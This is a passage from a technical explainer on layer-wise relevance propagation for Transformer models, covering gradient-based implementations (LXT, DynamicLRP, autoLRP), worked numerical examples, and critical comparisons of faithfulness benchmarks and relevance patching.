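The difference from explicit LRP is clearest at a residual addition, where explicit LRP doubles the relevance unless the plus sign has its own rule. In the earlier example, with terms of 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4, the gradient at the sum is 1. The plus sign passes this gradient to both terms, and multiplying by their values gives 3 and 1, as LRP-0 requires. Dividing the attention scores by √d needs no special handling either. The division shrinks the gradient by a factor of √d, but the undivided scores are larger by the same factor, so the product of gradient and score doesn't change.

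This calculation never divides by a neuron's total, so linear layers need no stabiliser. Arras and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the size of the stabiliser ε in explicit LRP is rather arbitrary. They ran their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, in bfloat16 and the others in double precision. They found that precision had almost no effect on their benchmark results.

### Normalisation, activation functions and attention

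RMSNorm divides a vector x by its root mean square, g(x). The modified version computes

x/[g(x)]

With a constant divisor, each output depends only on the input in the same position, so the fraction is 1, which is the identity rule. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and the modified version leaves that linear step unchanged. For the earlier vector (3, −1, −2), the divisor is 2.16, and the derivatives of the first output are 0.309, −0.154 and −0.154. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.93, 0.15 and 0.31, which add up to the output of 1.39. Their proportions are 67, 11 and 22 per cent, the same as under CP-LRP.

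An activation function f becomes

x·[f(x)/x]

The derivative is now f(x)/x, so the fraction is again 1. Without this substitution, the ordinary gradient of SiLU would pass back 127 per cent of the relevance at x = 1. At x = −2, where SiLU slopes downward, it would pass back −76 per cent, turning evidence for the output into evidence against it. When x is zero, f(x)/x is undefined, so the program returns a constant zero instead. No relevance is lost, because an activation of zero contributes nothing to the next linear layer.

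CP-LRP's rule for attention takes a single stop-gradient:

O = [A]V

The derivative of output oⱼ with respect to value vᵢ is the attention weight Aⱼᵢ, so the fraction is Aⱼᵢvᵢ/oⱼ, as in the explicit rule. The backward pass can therefore skip the softmax and the product QKᵀ.

### Halving the gradient for AttnLRP

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Arras and colleagues get the same result by replacing the product ab with

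0.5·ab + [0.5·ab]

The forward pass still returns ab, but only the part outside the brackets has a derivative. The fraction for a is (a/(ab))·0.5b, which is one half, and the same holds for b.

For example, multiplying an attention weight of 0.5 by a value of 4 gives an output of 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the gradient there is 1. The gradient at the weight is then half the value, 0.5·4 = 2, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.5 gives a relevance of 1. The gradient at the value is half the weight, 0.5·0.5 = 0.25, and multiplying it by the value of 4 also gives a relevance of 1.

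The softmax needs no change. If sᵢ is the attention weight for score xᵢ and gᵢ is the gradient at that weight, an ordinary backward pass gives the score a gradient of sᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼgⱼ). Since sᵢgᵢ is the relevance of the weight, multiplying this gradient by xᵢ gives AttnLRP's softmax rule. In the earlier head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 6, the halved gradients at the weights are 0.5 and 3. The backward pass through the softmax turns them into gradients of −0.4 and 0.4 at the scores. Multiplying these by the scores of 1.386 and 0 gives relevances of −0.55 and 0, as before.

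Since each step of a backward pass only multiplies and adds gradients, the halving can also happen outside the attention calculation. The values pass through one product and the queries and keys through two, so the three methods differ only in how much they scale the gradients leaving an attention layer:

| Method | Queries and keys | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 | 1 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 1 |
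| AttnLRP | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Scaling the gradients of the queries, keys and values doesn't require the attention map, so a fused attention function can stay in place as long as it supports an ordinary backward pass, which training needs anyway. Explicit AttnLRP and the attention methods both need the map, so fused attention has to be switched off to use them. Scaling the gradients still gives the relevance of every token, but not of individual attention weights.

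### Patching a model in practice

For AttnLRP, modified gradient×input has to change the gradients of six of the fifteen steps in the LLaMA block described earlier: the two RMSNorms, the two matrix products in attention, SiLU, and the multiplication of gate and signal. The other nine keep their ordinary gradients.

LXT packages these changes as its efficient mode, which it recommends for most users. A function called `monkey_patch` replaces the relevant parts of a model's code while the program runs, so the user doesn't edit any files. In outline:

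```
monkey_patch(llama_code)            # change a few operations
embeddings.requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=embeddings)
logits[chosen_token].backward()     # ordinary backward pass
relevance = (embeddings * embeddings.grad).sum(-1)
```

The last line sums the entries of each embedding vector to give one number per token. The same multiplication gives relevance at any hidden layer if the program keeps that layer's activations and gradients.

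LXT describes this mode as "significantly faster" than the explicit one, without giving a figure. The best available measurement is the speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times reported earlier for LRPx, a separate toolbox by Arras and colleagues, over explicit LXT. That figure is a median over 1,000 sentences on two kinds of Nvidia graphics card. LXT's efficient mode uses the same technique as LRPx, so it should gain about as much speed. Arras and colleagues measured only time, so the effect on memory is less clear, but in principle the efficient mode should need about as much memory as an ordinary backward pass.

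A mistake in a patch also does less harm than a missing rule in Zennit, which leaves numbers that are neither relevance nor gradient×input. An operation the patch misses follows gradient×input, which is correct for a linear layer but makes almost all the relevance disappear at a normalisation layer. The model's outputs are the same whether or not the patch is complete, so comparing them before and after patching won't reveal the problem. The zero-bias test described earlier is still necessary.

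### LRP-γ needs a second calculation

LRP-γ changes the linear layers themselves, which are the ones modified gradient×input otherwise leaves alone. Arras and colleagues prove that a closely related rule, the z⁺-rule, fits the same form. They replace a neuron's total z with

z⁺·[z/z⁺]

where z⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions. The derivative of z⁺ selects those contributions, and the constant ratio rescales them without changing the neuron's output. If a neuron has no positive contributions, the program treats its whole total as a constant and passes no relevance down.

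The same algebra works for LRP-γ. Let zᵧ be the total after adding γ times each positive contribution, and replace z with zᵧ·[z/zᵧ]. For non-negative activations, input i then receives the fraction aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺)/zᵧ, which is the explicit rule. In the small worked network with γ = 1, the second hidden neuron has z = 2·1 − 0.5·2 = 1 and zᵧ = 4·1 − 0.5·2 = 3, so the constant ratio is 1/3. Multiplying the derivatives, 4/3 and −1/6, by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 4/3 and −1/3, the same shares as before.

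LRP-γ fits the method but makes it less simple. Every linear layer that uses the rule has to run a second time with altered weights, and the calculation needs a division again. The version for Transformers, which favours contributions with the same sign as the total, has to handle positive and negative totals separately. Vision models gain less from the method than language models do, because they depend on LRP-γ and language models don't.

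The bounded-input rule for pixels needs one more adjustment, because multiplying a gradient by a pixel value of zero gives zero. A program can treat the lowest and highest possible pixel values as two extra inputs, multiply each by its own gradient, and add the results to the pixel's share of the relevance.

### Rules for operations instead of modules

Patching still requires someone to find the right places in each model family's code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (December 2025, revised February 2026) proposes to remove that step with a program called DynamicLRP, which works on the computation graph that PyTorch builds for the backward pass. New kinds of module are mostly new arrangements of the same tensor operations, so DynamicLRP has rules for the operations. It covers 47 of them, including addition, matrix multiplication, softmax, pooling, reshaping and PyTorch's fused attention function.

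The program starts at the output and works back to the inputs. For each node, it keeps a count of the later operations that used the node's result and have not yet sent relevance back. When the count reaches zero, the node has all its relevance and the program can process it. The program can therefore handle branches without the difficulty they cause in the plain loop over layers.

The graph lacks some of the values LRP needs. Dividing the relevance of c = a + b between a and b requires their values, but computing the gradient doesn't, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is always 1. PyTorch therefore saves memory by not keeping them. It does keep the factors of a product, because the derivative of ab with respect to a is b. DynamicLRP has to recover the missing values for addition, for sums and averages over a tensor, and for operations that join or split tensors.

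It does this with what the paper calls a promise, a record that holds the relevance that has reached the addition. For each missing value, the promise sends out a branch that continues through the graph towards the inputs. Whenever the branch passes an operation whose output isn't available, it stores how to repeat that operation forward and how to pass relevance back through it. When the branch reaches a node whose output the program can recover from saved numbers, it repeats the stored operations to rebuild the missing value. Once it has all the values, the promise divides the relevance and sends each share through the stored rules to the node where its branch stopped.

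Suppose a sum has a relevance of 4. One term is 3, a reshaped copy of a ReLU's output, and the other is 1, the output of a linear layer. Reshaping saves no values, so the first branch stores the reshape and continues to the ReLU, where the 3 is available. The second branch can recompute the 1 from the inputs and weights that the linear layer saved. Once the promise has both terms, it assigns them relevances of 3 and 1, and the 3 goes back through the reshape to the ReLU. This search always ends, because every path through the graph leads to an input or a parameter, whose value is available.

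A term of a sum can itself be a sum, as when one residual addition follows another. The inner addition then creates its own promise, which has to recover its terms and add them before the outer promise can divide any relevance. Values therefore travel up through the nested promises before relevance travels down.

### The deadlock at residual connections

The search can block itself at a residual connection, which computes x + F(x). The addition needs both terms. One branch of the search finds F(x) at the last layer of F, but that layer then has to wait for its relevance until the promise is complete. The other branch traces x back to the operation that produced it.

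Normally the program is not allowed to process that operation yet, because x is also an input to F, and F has not passed back any relevance. F is waiting for the promise, the promise is waiting for x, and the operation that produced x is waiting for F.

DynamicLRP breaks the cycle by separating values from relevance. It fetches the value of x early along the branch, but holds back the relevance at that point. Once both terms are known, the promise can divide the relevance and give F its share. The program then works through F as usual. It processes the operation that produced x only when both shares have arrived, so every node still passes on its relevance exactly once.

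Rebuilding the missing values takes at most about one additional forward pass, because no two branches store the same operation. The extra memory grows with the number of promises and the size of the largest activation. In a 779-node Vision Transformer, 224 nodes create promises, but the branches repeat only 27 operations. DynamicLRP also saves the paths it has found, so later runs on the same architecture skip the search.

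autoLRP, a PyTorch package released in 2026, deals with the missing values more directly. Before the forward pass, it replaces a handful of operations with versions that save the numbers the rules need, and it writes out fused attention as separate steps. The user wraps the input, runs the unmodified model, and calls `.lrp()` on the chosen logit. This avoids the search for missing values, but the program has to hold on to more numbers from the start.

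### Coverage, speed and faithfulness

The newest version of *Always Keep Your Promises* reports rules for 31,464 of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models. The one node without a rule is a weight-normalisation step in the speech model Wav2Vec2. The models include image classifiers, speech models, language models and Mamba, and none needed its own code. The node counts for the individual models add up to only 30,865, so the stated total is 600 too high, but only one node lacks a rule in either case.

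The paper measures faithfulness by running the masking test in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and calculating the area between the two curves (larger is better).

| Model | Method | Score | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| Vision Transformer | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| Vision Transformer | Gradient×input | −0.003 | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
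| VGG-16 | LRP in Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

On the Vision Transformer, DynamicLRP is as faithful as AttnLRP and 62 per cent faster, but uses two thirds more memory. On VGG-16 it scores slightly higher than Zennit but is slower and uses more memory. Removing the pixels it ranked least relevant did less damage than with Zennit, as it should, but so did removing the pixels it ranked most relevant, which should do more damage.

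Plain gradient×input is more than six times as fast as DynamicLRP, though it scores no better than a random ordering on the Vision Transformer. Modified gradient×input runs nearly the same backward pass, so it would probably also be much faster. The paper labels its AttnLRP baseline "Zennit (Attn-LRP)", which suggests that DynamicLRP was faster than a slow explicit implementation and might well be slower than LXT's efficient mode. The memory figures are harder to believe, because AttnLRP used less than half as much memory as plain gradient×input when it should need at least roughly as much. The runs may have had different settings.

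Results on language models were mixed. On LLaMA 3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored 3.73 on film reviews and DynamicLRP scored 3.18. On next-token prediction for Wikipedia text, the scores were 3.16 and 2.59. *Always Keep Your Promises* attributes the gap to AttnLRP's sharper peaks, which it says rank-based measures favour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score depends only on the order in which tokens are removed, and sharpening the peaks without changing that order would leave the score the same.

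The choice of rules is a more likely cause of the lower scores. DynamicLRP used LRP-γ with γ = 1 in the linear layers, whereas AttnLRP was designed to use LRP-ε in language models. Promises only recover missing values, so the lower scores aren't evidence against them.

The question-answering test measured how often the most relevant token fell inside the annotated answer. With BERT, the rate was 57.9 per cent for DynamicLRP and 51.7 per cent for AttnLRP. DynamicLRP reached 93.7 per cent with RoBERTa-large and 95.1 per cent with Flan-T5-large. AttnLRP has no results for these two models because the implementation used doesn't support them. DynamicLRP's clearest advantage is that it can run on them.

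The descriptions of the data contain several slips. The text gives CIFAR-10 as the source of the Vision Transformer images, but one caption refers to the "ImageNet CIFAR-10 test set", which combines the names of two datasets. The description of the question-answering experiments mentions RoBERTa and Flan-T5 but omits BERT, which appears in the results. For RoBERTa, the share of top tokens that fall inside the model's own predicted answer is 88.9 per cent in one place and 97.5 per cent in another. These slips don't affect how promises work, but they are a reason not to rely on a difference as small as that between 1.77 and 1.69.

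### Having a rule is not the same as having the right one

Someone still had to choose the 47 rules, and some of the choices are debatable. For a sum a + b, DynamicLRP assigns the fraction |a|/(|a| + |b|) of the relevance to a. This prevents enormous relevances of opposite sign when the two terms nearly cancel, but Bach and colleagues used the same scheme as an example of a bad algorithm because it ignores whether a term raised or lowered the result.

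In the small worked network, the two terms of the output 2h₁ − h₂ contribute 6 and −1. If the program computes the output as a matrix product, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 6 and −1. If it multiplies first and then adds the two terms, DynamicLRP's rule for sums assigns about 4.29 and 0.71. Both programs compute the same function, and both count as fully covered.

Splitting a module into operations can also bypass a rule designed for the whole module. The code for RMSNorm in LLaMA squares the entries of a vector, averages them, takes the reciprocal of the square root and multiplies the vector by the result. DynamicLRP's list has an entry for LayerNorm but none for RMSNorm, so it has to handle these steps one by one. Suppose a program applied AttnLRP's equal split to the multiplication, divided the relevance of the average in proportion to the squares, and used the identity rule for the other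 two steps. If the input were (3, −1, −2), the 3 would receive half the relevance of the first output directly and 9/14 of the other half through the average, or 82 per cent in all. The −1 would get 4 per cent and the −2 would get 14 per cent. The identity rule for the whole module would give everything to the 3. The relevances add up correctly in both cases, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the difference.

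Some rules depend on the role an operation plays, which the graph doesn't record. Applying CP-LRP requires identifying which factor of the matrix product AV contains the attention weights, but the graph represents AV like any other matrix product. autoLRP therefore runs extra code that checks how the factors were computed, such as whether one came out of a softmax, and labels the product accordingly. A configuration table with ready-made settings for CP-LRP and AttnLRP then assigns the rules, and the program stops with an error if an operation has no entry.

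A rule can also be present and correctly labelled but work poorly. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compared LRP with the effect of removing one token at a time. Blocking relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does, brought LRP's results significantly closer to those of token removal, especially in the middle and later layers. An implementation that covered every operation in AttnLRP would include the softmax rule that made the agreement worse.

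An LRP method that can run on any architecture still requires users to choose settings such as γ. The DynamicLRP experiments used a γ of 1 for LLaMA and 0.001 for question answering.

Some new operations require more thought than others. A new activation function that returns zero for an input of zero fits the formula x·[f(x)/x] without further derivation. A mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral is harder, because a router computes weights for several feed-forward networks and multiplies their outputs by those weights. A tool can find that multiplication automatically, but someone has to decide whether the router's weights should receive relevance, as in AttnLRP, or count as constants, as in CP-LRP.

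## Are LRP's explanations accurate enough to justify the work?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large model's prediction, so every test of LRP is indirect. The most common test removes parts of the input in order of relevance and measures how the output changes. Other tests use tasks where researchers know which word should matter, or compare relevance with the measured effect of changing one part of the input or the model. LRP does well in many of these tests, but the best version varies by test.

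### Removal tests and their weakness

The masking tests that Chefer and colleagues ran on Vision Transformers are perturbation tests. If an attribution is faithful, masking the most relevant parts first lowers the score of the original prediction quickly, while starting with the least relevant lowers it slowly.

Achtibat and colleagues use the area between the curves from the two runs, as the DynamicLRP experiments do. Random relevances produce roughly the same curve in both runs, so they score about zero. The area also depends on the model and the data, so it only makes sense to compare methods on the same task.

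A photograph with half its patches blanked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing patches mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. BERT partly meets the second condition if the test uses its mask token, because BERT learned by filling in masked words. Most image classifiers and left-to-right language models don't meet it.

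*AttributionLab* (2023) tested how much this matters, using networks and data designed so that the correct attribution was known in advance. It simulated the effect of unfamiliar inputs and compared how methods ranked in perturbation tests with how they ranked against the known attribution. It concluded that the perturbation tests were unreliable.

Using the area between two curves helps somewhat, because both runs contain strange inputs and some of the effect cancels out. But the inputs may not be equally strange, since following a smooth heatmap blanks out a connected region, while following a noisy one leaves scattered holes.

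Some metrics may not measure anything useful. Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the change in output with each group's total attribution. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a version of LRP for more kinds of vision Transformer, compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures. It found this metric indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where it was defined.

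LRP also has more settings than most methods, and researchers often choose them with the same kind of test whose results they report. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies models of gene activity, found LRP the most faithful method on every architecture it evaluated. But it had also used that evaluation to choose the best combination of propagation rules for each architecture. It ranked the genes using separate sets of cells, which guards against fitting the rules to particular cells, but a method tested in many variants still has an advantage over one tested in a single version.

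### AttnLRP against gradient-weighted attention

Achtibat and colleagues published the most cited comparison in 2024. They ran perturbation tests on a Vision Transformer and on LLaMA 2-7b, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. They tested two other models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer. The gradient-weighted rollout in the table is Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method, which needs only hooks on the attention maps. Higher scores are better in every column.

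| Method | Vision Transformer (ViT-B-16) | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
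| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, though it tied for best on Flan-T5-XL. But gradient-weighted rollout, which needs only a few hooks, beat CP-LRP with LRP-ε in four of the five columns. A programmer who implemented LRP in 2022 could therefore easily have ended up with worse explanations than rollout would have given.

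The reason AttnLRP did better also differs between columns. On the Vision Transformer, almost all the improvement came from LRP-γ. On Mixtral, AttnLRP put the top token inside the answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to Mixtral's expert layers, whose router adds another softmax and more products. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the gap was 3 points. The rules for queries and keys may therefore matter less than the Mixtral result suggests.

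AttnLRP's developers ran this test themselves. They made some effort to be fair, tuning the settings of several rival methods and giving CP-LRP the benefit of LRP-γ. They also reported that AtMan outscored their method on Mixtral, 0.83 to 0.72, when they measured how well all the positive relevance overlapped with the annotated answer. Gradient-weighted rollout scored only 0.40 because it spread a lot of relevance over the background.

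The question-answering test also has a weakness, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the model relies only on the words in the annotated answer, but a model also needs the question and the surrounding sentence to know which words to pick.

### Why the 2021 experiment came out differently

*Playing the Network Backward* reports a newer comparison on the same type of Vision Transformer. It introduces a method based on game theory and uses AttnLRP and the methods of Chefer and colleagues as baselines. The researchers tuned the adjustable methods on 50 images and tested every method on 565 others. They measured how much of the attribution fell inside the object's outline and how high the output stayed while they removed the first 20 per cent of the pixels.

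| Method | Share inside the outline (higher is better) | Output during removal (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 (no LRP) | 0.533 | 7.62 | 0.03 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 (with LRP) | 0.615 | 7.60 | 0.15 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Game-based method | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

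The second and third rows nearly repeat the 2021 experiment in which Chefer and colleagues found that LRP added nothing to their method. That finding holds in the removal test, where the scores are 7.62 and 7.60. But the version with LRP placed more of its attribution on the object.

LRP-γ and AttnLRP did clearly better than both in the removal test. These two LRP methods carry relevance all the way to the input, whereas the 2021 experiment tested LRP only as one part of an attention method. The choice of rule also matters. Even in the 2024 comparison, CP-LRP with LRP-ε scored about the same as gradient-weighted rollout on the Vision Transformer, and LRP did better only with LRP-γ.

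The game-based method follows the αβ-rule, with extra settings that concentrate relevance on fewer routes through the network. It found the object best but did worse than both LRP methods in the removal test, even when the researchers chose its settings for that test. The two goals can conflict. If a classifier uses the water around a boat as evidence for "boat", a heatmap that highlights the water is more faithful but matches the boat's outline less well.

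These results may not carry over to other images or architectures. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues matched the outlines better than LRP, but LRP still led in the removal tests. *HiLRP* found no earlier attribution method that was reliable on every family of vision Transformer. The existing LRP rules conserve relevance only in models where every patch can attend to every other patch. On other designs, the LRP programs either stopped at an unsupported layer or lost relevance without warning.

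### Does the relevance land on the right word?

Tests with a known answer avoid altering the input. Arras and colleagues built one from English grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". They collected about 29,000 real sentences and used a parser to find the subject of each verb. They then explained the difference between the logits for the plural and singular forms of the verb, using only sentences where the model gave the correct form the higher logit.

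They tested six language models and measured relevance in four ways. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. The gradient column uses the size of the gradient at each token, without multiplying by the input.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8 | 77.5 | – | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
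| BERT large | 56.0 | 64.1 | – | 55.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit, an alternative to LRP that Ferrando and others published in 2023, splits a logit into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, and traces only the attention part back to the input tokens. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants. It is no easier to program than LRP, since it needs a second forward pass written for each architecture. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama but not to BERT, which would have required a substantial redesign.

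No method was best on every model. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2, and the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT base. CP-LRP beat AttnLRP on both GPT-2 models but did worse on the other four. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the results differ so much between model families with such similar components, so nobody can say in advance which set of rules to implement for a new model.

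The gradient's success on BERT didn't extend to the Llama models either. There it did little better than random numbers, while both versions of LRP still found the subject most of the time. Gradient×input was close to random on GPT-2, which at least shows that LRP's special rules for Transformers have some effect.

Two of the other measures, the subject's rank among all the tokens and the share of positive relevance that fell on the subject, gave broadly similar rankings of the methods. No method put more than 41 per cent of the positive relevance on the subject. This isn't necessarily an error, since the model may well also use words such as "these" or "both", which reveal that a noun is plural.

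The fourth measure didn't work. It counted a token as correct if it was the subject and had positive relevance, or if it was any other word and had zero or negative relevance. Random numbers scored 50 per cent, and both versions of LRP scored lower on every model. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is based on a wrong assumption about signs, which seems right. A test can therefore seem sensible and still rank random numbers above every serious method.

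The labels can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark of this kind took the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small for the rank of the subject rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The corrected labels come from an automatic parser, so they also contain some errors.

Arras and colleagues didn't include gradient-weighted attention, so their benchmark can't show whether that method, which needs only a few hooks, would have been accurate enough. They work at the institute where AttnLRP originated, and two of them helped develop it, but the mixed results don't suggest that they favoured it.

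### Comparing relevance with the removal of one word

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses a different standard, leave-one-out, which occludes one token at a time and measures the change in the logit. A method that predicted these changes from a single backward pass would save many runs of the model.

The paper first argues that AttnLRP's rule for products can't predict leave-one-out importance. In the earlier example of 2·3·4, setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so leave-one-out gives all three factors the same importance. AttnLRP gives one factor twice as much as each of the others, and which one depends on how the multiplications are grouped. Shares of 8 each would at least have the right proportions, and AttnLRP's formula for three factors gives those shares if the program multiplies all three in one step.

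In the small digit classifier mentioned earlier, where attention has no softmax, AttnLRP's relevance had almost no correlation with leave-one-out under either grouping (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical results for both groupings, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Removing the dependence on grouping would therefore not be enough to make the scores agree with leave-one-out.

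The main experiment used BERT on two sets of film reviews, one of single sentences and one of full-length reviews. CP-LRP blocks relevance at the softmax, so comparing it with AttnLRP shows the effect of bypassing that step. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out and its score in the perturbation test.

| Method | Sentences: correlation | Sentences: perturbation score | Full reviews: correlation | Full reviews: perturbation score |
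|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation for sentences but made almost no difference for full reviews. When the researchers bypassed it in one layer at a time, the biggest gains for sentences came at about the sixth and tenth of BERT's 12 layers, and in some early layers AttnLRP's treatment could be better than bypassing.

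In this table, leave-one-out did worse than both versions of LRP in the perturbation test, and on full reviews it scored less than half as much. This is strange because leave-one-out uses the true effect of removing each word, so one might expect it to give the best order for removing them.

The likely reason is redundancy. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a confident prediction, removing one changes the prediction very little. Leave-one-out therefore rates both words as unimportant, although removing both would change the prediction. LRP divides the score that the two words jointly produced, so both get some relevance. Long reviews repeat themselves more, which would also explain why no method agreed well with leave-one-out on them.

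A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that LRP is wrong. It does show that users shouldn't treat a token's relevance as a prediction of how the model's output would change without that token. The experiment also removed tokens through BERT's attention mask, which may produce inputs unlike the training data, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Finding the components behind a behaviour

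Researchers who study how language models work often care more about which parts of the network produce a behaviour than about the input words. They can use LRP to estimate the contribution of neurons outside attention, which they can't do with gradient-weighted attention.

*RelP* uses this for the indirect object identification task. Given "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two names. The standard way to find the responsible components is activation patching. It runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's output with its output from the second prompt, and measures how the difference between the two names' logits changes. This directly measures cause and effect, but it takes a separate run for every component.

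Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. If a component's output rises from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3·0.4 = 1.2. *RelP* introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, the component's relevance divided by its activation. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

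The researchers tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, and calculated how closely each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. They did this for the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, and for the residual stream, which is the running sum that the layers add to. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

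| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Across all eight models, relevance patching was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 large, its estimates were very close to the true effects, while the other method's estimates had no relation to them. This is stronger evidence than a perturbation test gives, because each estimate can be checked against a measured effect. Activation patching also uses natural inputs, since both prompts are ordinary English, but mixing activations from two runs can still produce unusual states inside the model.

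These gains took very little code. On GPT-2, the experiments in *RelP* changed only the normalisation layers and the activation functions, each with a stop-gradient. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also needed the equal split for their gates. Everything else, including the softmax and the products in attention, kept its ordinary gradient. *RelP* lists CP-LRP's rule for attention weights as an option, but the experiments didn't use it.

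The results were weakest on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, where the highest correlation was 0.62. The prompts also all came from three fixed templates. The researchers suggest that more careful rules for attention might help, so the version that takes less compute may not be enough for larger models.

A second experiment searched for the features that handle subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of more interpretable quantities. Relevance patching found sets of features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has since adopted relevance patching, with much the same replacement rules, to study whether such sets of components are consistent and specific to a task.

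A newer method does better given plenty of computing time. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component of a model. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-scoring components, replaces most of the activity in the others with activity from a different prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour.

They compared this with AttnLRP, integrated gradients and other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether the top-ranked components can reproduce a behaviour by themselves. Their method beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, it scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

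The comparison isn't entirely fair to LRP, because the new method trains directly on something close to what the benchmark measures. That method took 5,000 training steps in the larger experiments and gives one ranking for a whole task, whereas LRP can explain a single prediction with one backward pass. But for someone who has a set of example prompts and wants to know which components matter, LRP is a fast approximation and no longer the most accurate choice.

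### LRP as a working tool

If relevance helps to fix a model, it must contain some real information about that model. Allouche and Keshet's method shifts relevance from text to image or sound while a model generates its answer. Besides the improvement on yes-or-no questions described earlier, they report that the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image captions that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2 to 72 per cent. With two Qwen models, the captions mentioned non-existent objects less often and included more of the real ones.

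They also measured how much of the image's relevance fell inside the box around an object, using 100 pictures that contained the object. The share rose from 27 per cent to 35 per cent after seven adjustment steps, even though the method had no information about the boxes. That would be hard to explain if relevance were unrelated to what the model detects.

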